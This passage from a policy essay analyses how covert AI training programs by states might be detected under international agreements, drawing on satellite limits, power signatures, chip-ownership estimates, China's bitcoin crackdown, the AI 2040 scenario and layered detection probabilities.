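A photograph also can't reliably show what the machines are doing. Bitcoin miners, like AI developers, use a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, some as large as 500 MW. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) tried to identify AI data centers with a statistical model trained on facilities that already had public evidence of AI. The study treats the result as a way to choose promising candidates, not as proof that a particular facility runs AI.

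Detailed power measurements might show whether a data center is training a model or running a finished one for users. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and power use drops by about 30% during each exchange. The cycle repeats roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes using this rhythm to identify training. It tests the method only on simulated data, because measurements from whole data centers are proprietary, and its false-alarm rate would hold only if real sites behave like the simulation. An observer would also need a meter at the site or the power company's cooperation. The rhythm still wouldn't show whether the company had announced the model or kept it secret.

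### Hidden sites and hidden programs

Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility with 100,000 H100e would be hard to hide, although they can't rule out that someone could do it. At frontier scale they are probably right. A building that draws hundreds of megawatts needs cooling equipment, power lines and a large construction site, and for it to stay hidden, a government watching a rival country would have to miss all of them for months. Epoch measured Horinger using only commercial images and public documents, and intelligence agencies have better tools.

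But a secret program could run inside a known data center. Parshall's slow training run of 10²⁷ operations needs an average of 32 MW for two years, about 3% of the 946 MW stage of Colossus 2 and about a tenth of the capacity of Horinger's four AI buildings. Epoch's power estimates are often wrong by more than that, so subtracting the site's declared uses from its estimated power would not expose the run. In the Urals, the CIA could assign a power line to a closed city that it knew was enriching uranium, but at a data center with several tenants, the same line serves all of them.

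A larger program would be harder to fit into known sites without anyone noticing. Epoch projected that the largest training run in late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100e, more than twice the capacity of that Colossus 2 stage. A run that size would take up almost 90% of China's current AI computing, even by ChinaTalk's highest estimate. Chatbots would slow down, and cloud customers would notice that they had lost computing they had paid for, although they might blame a chip shortage.

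A modest training run hidden inside a known site is thus a serious possibility. A country with limited computing power is much less likely to be able to match the world's largest runs this way. The United States has far more computing power, so a classified American program could use a larger share of known sites before customers noticed. Satellites would give outsiders almost no warning of such a program, because the images would show the same buildings with the same fans running.

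Inspectors could learn much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking that declared data centers have no hidden rooms with undeclared chips and asking whether an owner's account of its computing makes sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would need to explain why. If an agreement gave inspectors that access, running a forbidden program at a large known site would become risky, and inspectors would worry mainly about undeclared sites too small for satellites to find.

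## How much computing could stay hidden

China has already tried to find undeclared computing sites on its own territory. In May 2021 the government began shutting down bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers race to solve numerical puzzles and earn new units of the digital currency. It could use the police, the power companies and the internet providers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research institute, estimated China's share of the world's bitcoin computing before and after:

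| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Reuters reported newer industry estimates in November 2025. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, put China's share at 14%, and the analysis firm CryptoQuant put it at 15 to 20%.

Cambridge got its data from mining pools, whose members combine their computing and share the earnings. The pools reported where their members' internet addresses appeared to be. These pools covered less than half of the network, and an internet address doesn't reliably show where a machine is. Cambridge thought that rerouted connections had inflated its figures for Germany and Ireland.

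The zero for July and August was almost certainly wrong. Nobody could have installed a fifth of the world's mining machines in one month, so Cambridge concluded that many Chinese miners had probably kept working in secret. Still, much of the shutdown was real. Anyone can estimate miners' total computing power from Bitcoin's public ledger, which shows how fast they are solving puzzles. That total fell by about half between May and early July 2021. AI data centers have no such ledger, so if a country hid AI chips, investigators would have no worldwide total to watch and no pool with a list of addresses.

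Chinese regulators traced the internet addresses that connected to mining pools, and they linked some in Zhejiang province to state institutions. Officials also checked for unusual electricity use, and Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for tips. Yet a great deal of mining survived. Cambridge estimated in 2025 that bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 15,800 MW. A 14% share of that is 2,200 MW, more than twice the IT power of the 946 MW stage of Colossus 2.

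That figure probably overstates how much AI computing could escape a determined search. Miners can work in small groups wherever power is cheap, while the chips in a large training run normally have to exchange results constantly. Local officials may also have tolerated mining they could have found. But China was searching its own territory, while inspectors looking for a covert government program would be searching another country's, where the local police might be guarding the site.

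### The chips without a known owner

Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's AI chips is the closest thing to a worldwide total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

These numbers are almost certainly in H100e, because Epoch's smuggling estimate implies a world total of roughly 20 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, call the units chips.

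Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the 4.5 million could be traced with more work, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is a judgment rather than a calculation and could be too high or too low. Many of the unknown owners are probably small companies with nothing to hide. But the 1.12 million for China is close to what Epoch thinks China bought legally or made itself, so the smuggled chips may be somewhere else in the count, perhaps still listed under companies that no longer have them.

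A chip's owner can be known even when its location is not. Epoch had traced owners for 78% of the total, but the sites it had identified by late 2025 held only 15%. A government could also take over chips from a company that had bought them openly, and those chips would not be counted as missing.

A million H100e in one place would need about 1,000 MW, as much as the largest known sites, and would be very hard to miss. Smaller sites are a bigger worry. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e "cannot be ruled out", though they have no evidence that any exist. The lower end of that range is roughly at the 10 MW satellite detection limit, which is based on sites that no one was trying to hide.

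How much a site of that size could do depends on what an agreement forbids. One of the strictest drafts is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e outside a monitored site. Other drafts set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. At the pace Parshall assumed for a slow training run, hidden chips would reach these limits in the following times:

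| Hidden computing | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 2.5 years | 25 years | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 500,000 H100e | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 1 month |

Under MIRI's draft, the smallest site that satellites can reliably find could break the main training limit in two days. Such a run would still be far from the frontier, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. But looking for large buildings can't enforce a limit that low. The draft's limit of 16 H100e addresses this by making it a violation to possess more than that, whatever the owner does with the chips. Chang Guang's 16 chips would have been allowed, though its training run would probably have needed approval.

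Searching building by building quickly becomes impractical below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW, although the estimate for that size is probably too low. The estimate for sites above 0.1 MW leaves out every building that nobody has labeled a data center.

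Counting chips at the factory is more promising because few companies make them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow, so they would need to find the existing hidden chips only once. Decentralized training across many small sites and more efficient training methods would both weaken all these bounds. However, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralized run so far at only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

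### A covert project in 2029

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed public picture of a covert project. Its main proposal, Plan A, is a 2029 agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the plan and regards the consequences it describes as predictions. In one branch, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

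Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains why the hidden share would be small. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through the records of designers, factories and customers, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that each side could audit. The forecasters expect this to locate 98.5% of the chips.

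The missing 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, which is six times what the covert project has in the scenario and close to the worst case. The group's fuller estimate is that China, if it started a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with 80% confidence. The median at one point was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. The scenario's 500,000 is toward the low end of the group's range.

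All of these shares are much smaller than today's, which is 5% (a million unaccounted H100e out of 20.2 million). The same share of the 2029 total would be 10 million. Plan A therefore depends on governments counting chips far better than outsiders can now. Governments probably could, because they could demand records that Epoch has never seen. But if a large share were still missing when the deal began, a covert project would take far less time than estimated.

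### Why the project would be slow

In the scenario's covert branch, the secret project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. If nobody slows down, the leading companies reach it in 2031, roughly a year after Plan A's pause would have taken full effect. One reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to make the progress those companies would make in about one.

The AI Futures Project replied that computing is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. About 100 million of the world's 200 million H100e would go to AI research and development, 200 times the covert project's 500,000.

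If progress were proportional to computing, one year's work would take 200 years. The scenario's dates imply a much weaker relationship, close to a square root, since the square root of 200 is about 14. The group's own model is more complicated, but this rule shows how sensitive the delay is to its assumptions. The last column shows what would happen if computing mattered less and progress slowed only with the cube root:

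| Hidden computing | Times less than open research | Years needed, square root | Years needed, cube root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 500 | 22 | 8 |
| 500,000 H100e | 200 | 14 | 6 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 67 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 million H100e | 33 | 6 | 3 |

Astral Codex Ten says that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade. The square-root rule gives six years, so the longer estimate is right only if progress depends more strongly on computing than that rule implies, or if something else slows the project. Nobody has data on how AI research would go with hundreds of times less computing than the frontier, and a twofold difference in the estimate could decide whether a covert project finishes before the agreement ends.

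Readers also objected that Plan A would help the covert project by requiring companies to publish their research, because the project could immediately use any more efficient method the companies discovered. The forecasters intend to limit this by slowing research on methods and letting progress come mostly from more computing, which a covert project can't copy. One reader doubted that regulators could slow such research by more than a factor of two, and argued that chips, factories and chip-making machines would be easier to control because they are physical objects. Past cases mostly support that reader, since inspectors had more success with trucks and magnets than with research.

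The same reader pointed out that chips may wear out after about five years of use. If half of them failed every five years and the project couldn't replace them, only about 70,000 of the 500,000 would still work after 14 years. The project would then be slower than in the scenario. This is a good reason to control new supply even if some old chips stay hidden.

Another proposal was to dismantle the whole supply chain for advanced chips. A member of the group replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips would then matter more. Under Plan A, everyone else would have powerful AI too, so the project would gain little. If everyone else had stopped, it could slowly pull ahead.

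The group is less precise about the chance of detection, calling discovery of a project this size "very likely". By 2040 in the scenario, the governments are confident that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and can monitor AI computing without exposing secrets. One of the forecasters gave such lie detectors only about a two-in-three chance of being developed in a world like Plan A's. The reader who wanted to dismantle the supply chain put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%. That figure is a guess, but no one has published a much better-founded one.

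### Six chances to catch a program

A project might escape one kind of search and still be caught by another. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would combine supply chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could undermine it. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm where known chips are. Physical inspections could start immediately but require access to the buildings. Chips could also report their location remotely, but this depends on security features built into the hardware.

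*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the most systematic case for combining methods. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, it proposes six "largely independent" layers:

1. Security features in the chips record what they do.
2. Devices on the network check the data that chips exchange.
3. Sensors measure signals such as power use.
4. Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations.
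5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. The first three layers still need substantial research, and a determined state could probably evade today's versions. The other three could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

If the checks really are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

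$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - (1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_n)$$

Each *d* is the detection rate of one check. Suppose each of the six checks would find a real program only 30% of the time. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or 12%, so together they would detect 88% of programs, more than the single 80% method in the earlier example.

False alarms add up too. If each check wrongly flags 2% of innocent countries, 11% of innocent countries will be flagged by at least one of the six. With the same 5% base rate as before, a country flagged by at least one check would have a 29% chance of running a real program. If inspectors waited for two alarms before acting, that probability would rise to 84%, but they would catch only 58% of programs.

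The calculation gets much worse if the checks tend to fail together. Suppose that 40% of covert programs have some feature that defeats all six checks, and that each check finds half of the others. Each check still has a detection rate of 30%, but together they find only 59%:

| How the six checks are related | Programs detected | Probability of a program after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 88% | 0.7% |
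| A shared weakness defeats all six in 40% of cases | 59% | 2.4% |
| All six succeed or fail together | 30% | 4.0% |

In the middle row, adding more checks with the same weakness could never raise the detection rate above 60%. Inspectors would gain more from even a poor check that doesn't share the weakness.

Shared weaknesses are common in the historical cases. In Iraq, experts' belief that magnets were obsolete affected how they read every kind of evidence. For AI, the most obvious shared weakness is an incomplete list of chips. A sensor attached to a known chip cannot directly observe an unknown one, so all three technical layers could miss an undeclared site. If only the three layers that rely on people still worked, each with a 30% detection rate, their combined rate would be 66%.

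Those three layers depend heavily on how many people know the secret and how likely each is to talk. If 2,000 people worked on a program and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 86%. If AI did most of the research and the staff fell to 200, that chance would be 18%.

Even one in a thousand may be far too optimistic. Biopreparat had about 30,000 weapons workers at its height and ran for roughly 15 years before Pasechnik defected, which means one decisive insider in up to 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a program with 2,000 people would have about a 4% chance of such an exposure in ten years, or perhaps 8% if Biopreparat's average staff was half its peak. The Soviet Union restricted travel and had no whistleblower program, so the rate under an AI agreement should be higher. But it would have to be many times higher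 before inspectors could treat a lack of insider reports as strong evidence that no covert program exists.

Repeating a check over more years helps only if each year brings a new chance of detection. A method with an independent 10% chance of success each year has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten years. But if it failed in the first year because the chips were missing from every record, it would probably fail in the tenth year for the same reason.

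### Lessons from arms control

An agreement also has to last longer than a covert project takes. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but that Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A covert project that needs 14 years to finish poses little threat if the agreement lasts ten years and a better one replaces it. If the agreement collapses and a new race begins, the project could give its owner a head start.

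Nuclear verification also had more time to develop. A reader of *AI 2040* observed that arms control took about 20 years to reach serious verification, even though the weapons barely changed during the negotiations. AI changes within months, so a treaty could easily describe systems that are already out of date. The same reader expected cheating to be quiet, deniable, and small enough to avoid retaliation. Even Plan A's goal of 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the computing has been verified could leave 200,000 H100e unverified out of 200 million.

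Responding to a discovery could be harder than making it. Under Plan A, each country would place its newest computing where the other could destroy it, to deter both from breaking the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that this threat is less credible than nuclear deterrence. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas evidence of dangerous AI work would more likely be a technical finding that experts disagree about. The AI Futures Project accepts that its plan leaves many disputes to be settled case by case, but still considers it a large improvement on having no agreement.

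The critique is persuasive about destroying data centers, which no sensible leader would do on a 29% chance of cheating, or probably even an 84% chance. Inspections require much less certainty, so a 29% chance would be ample reason to demand access to a suspicious building, and a refusal would be evidence of cheating.
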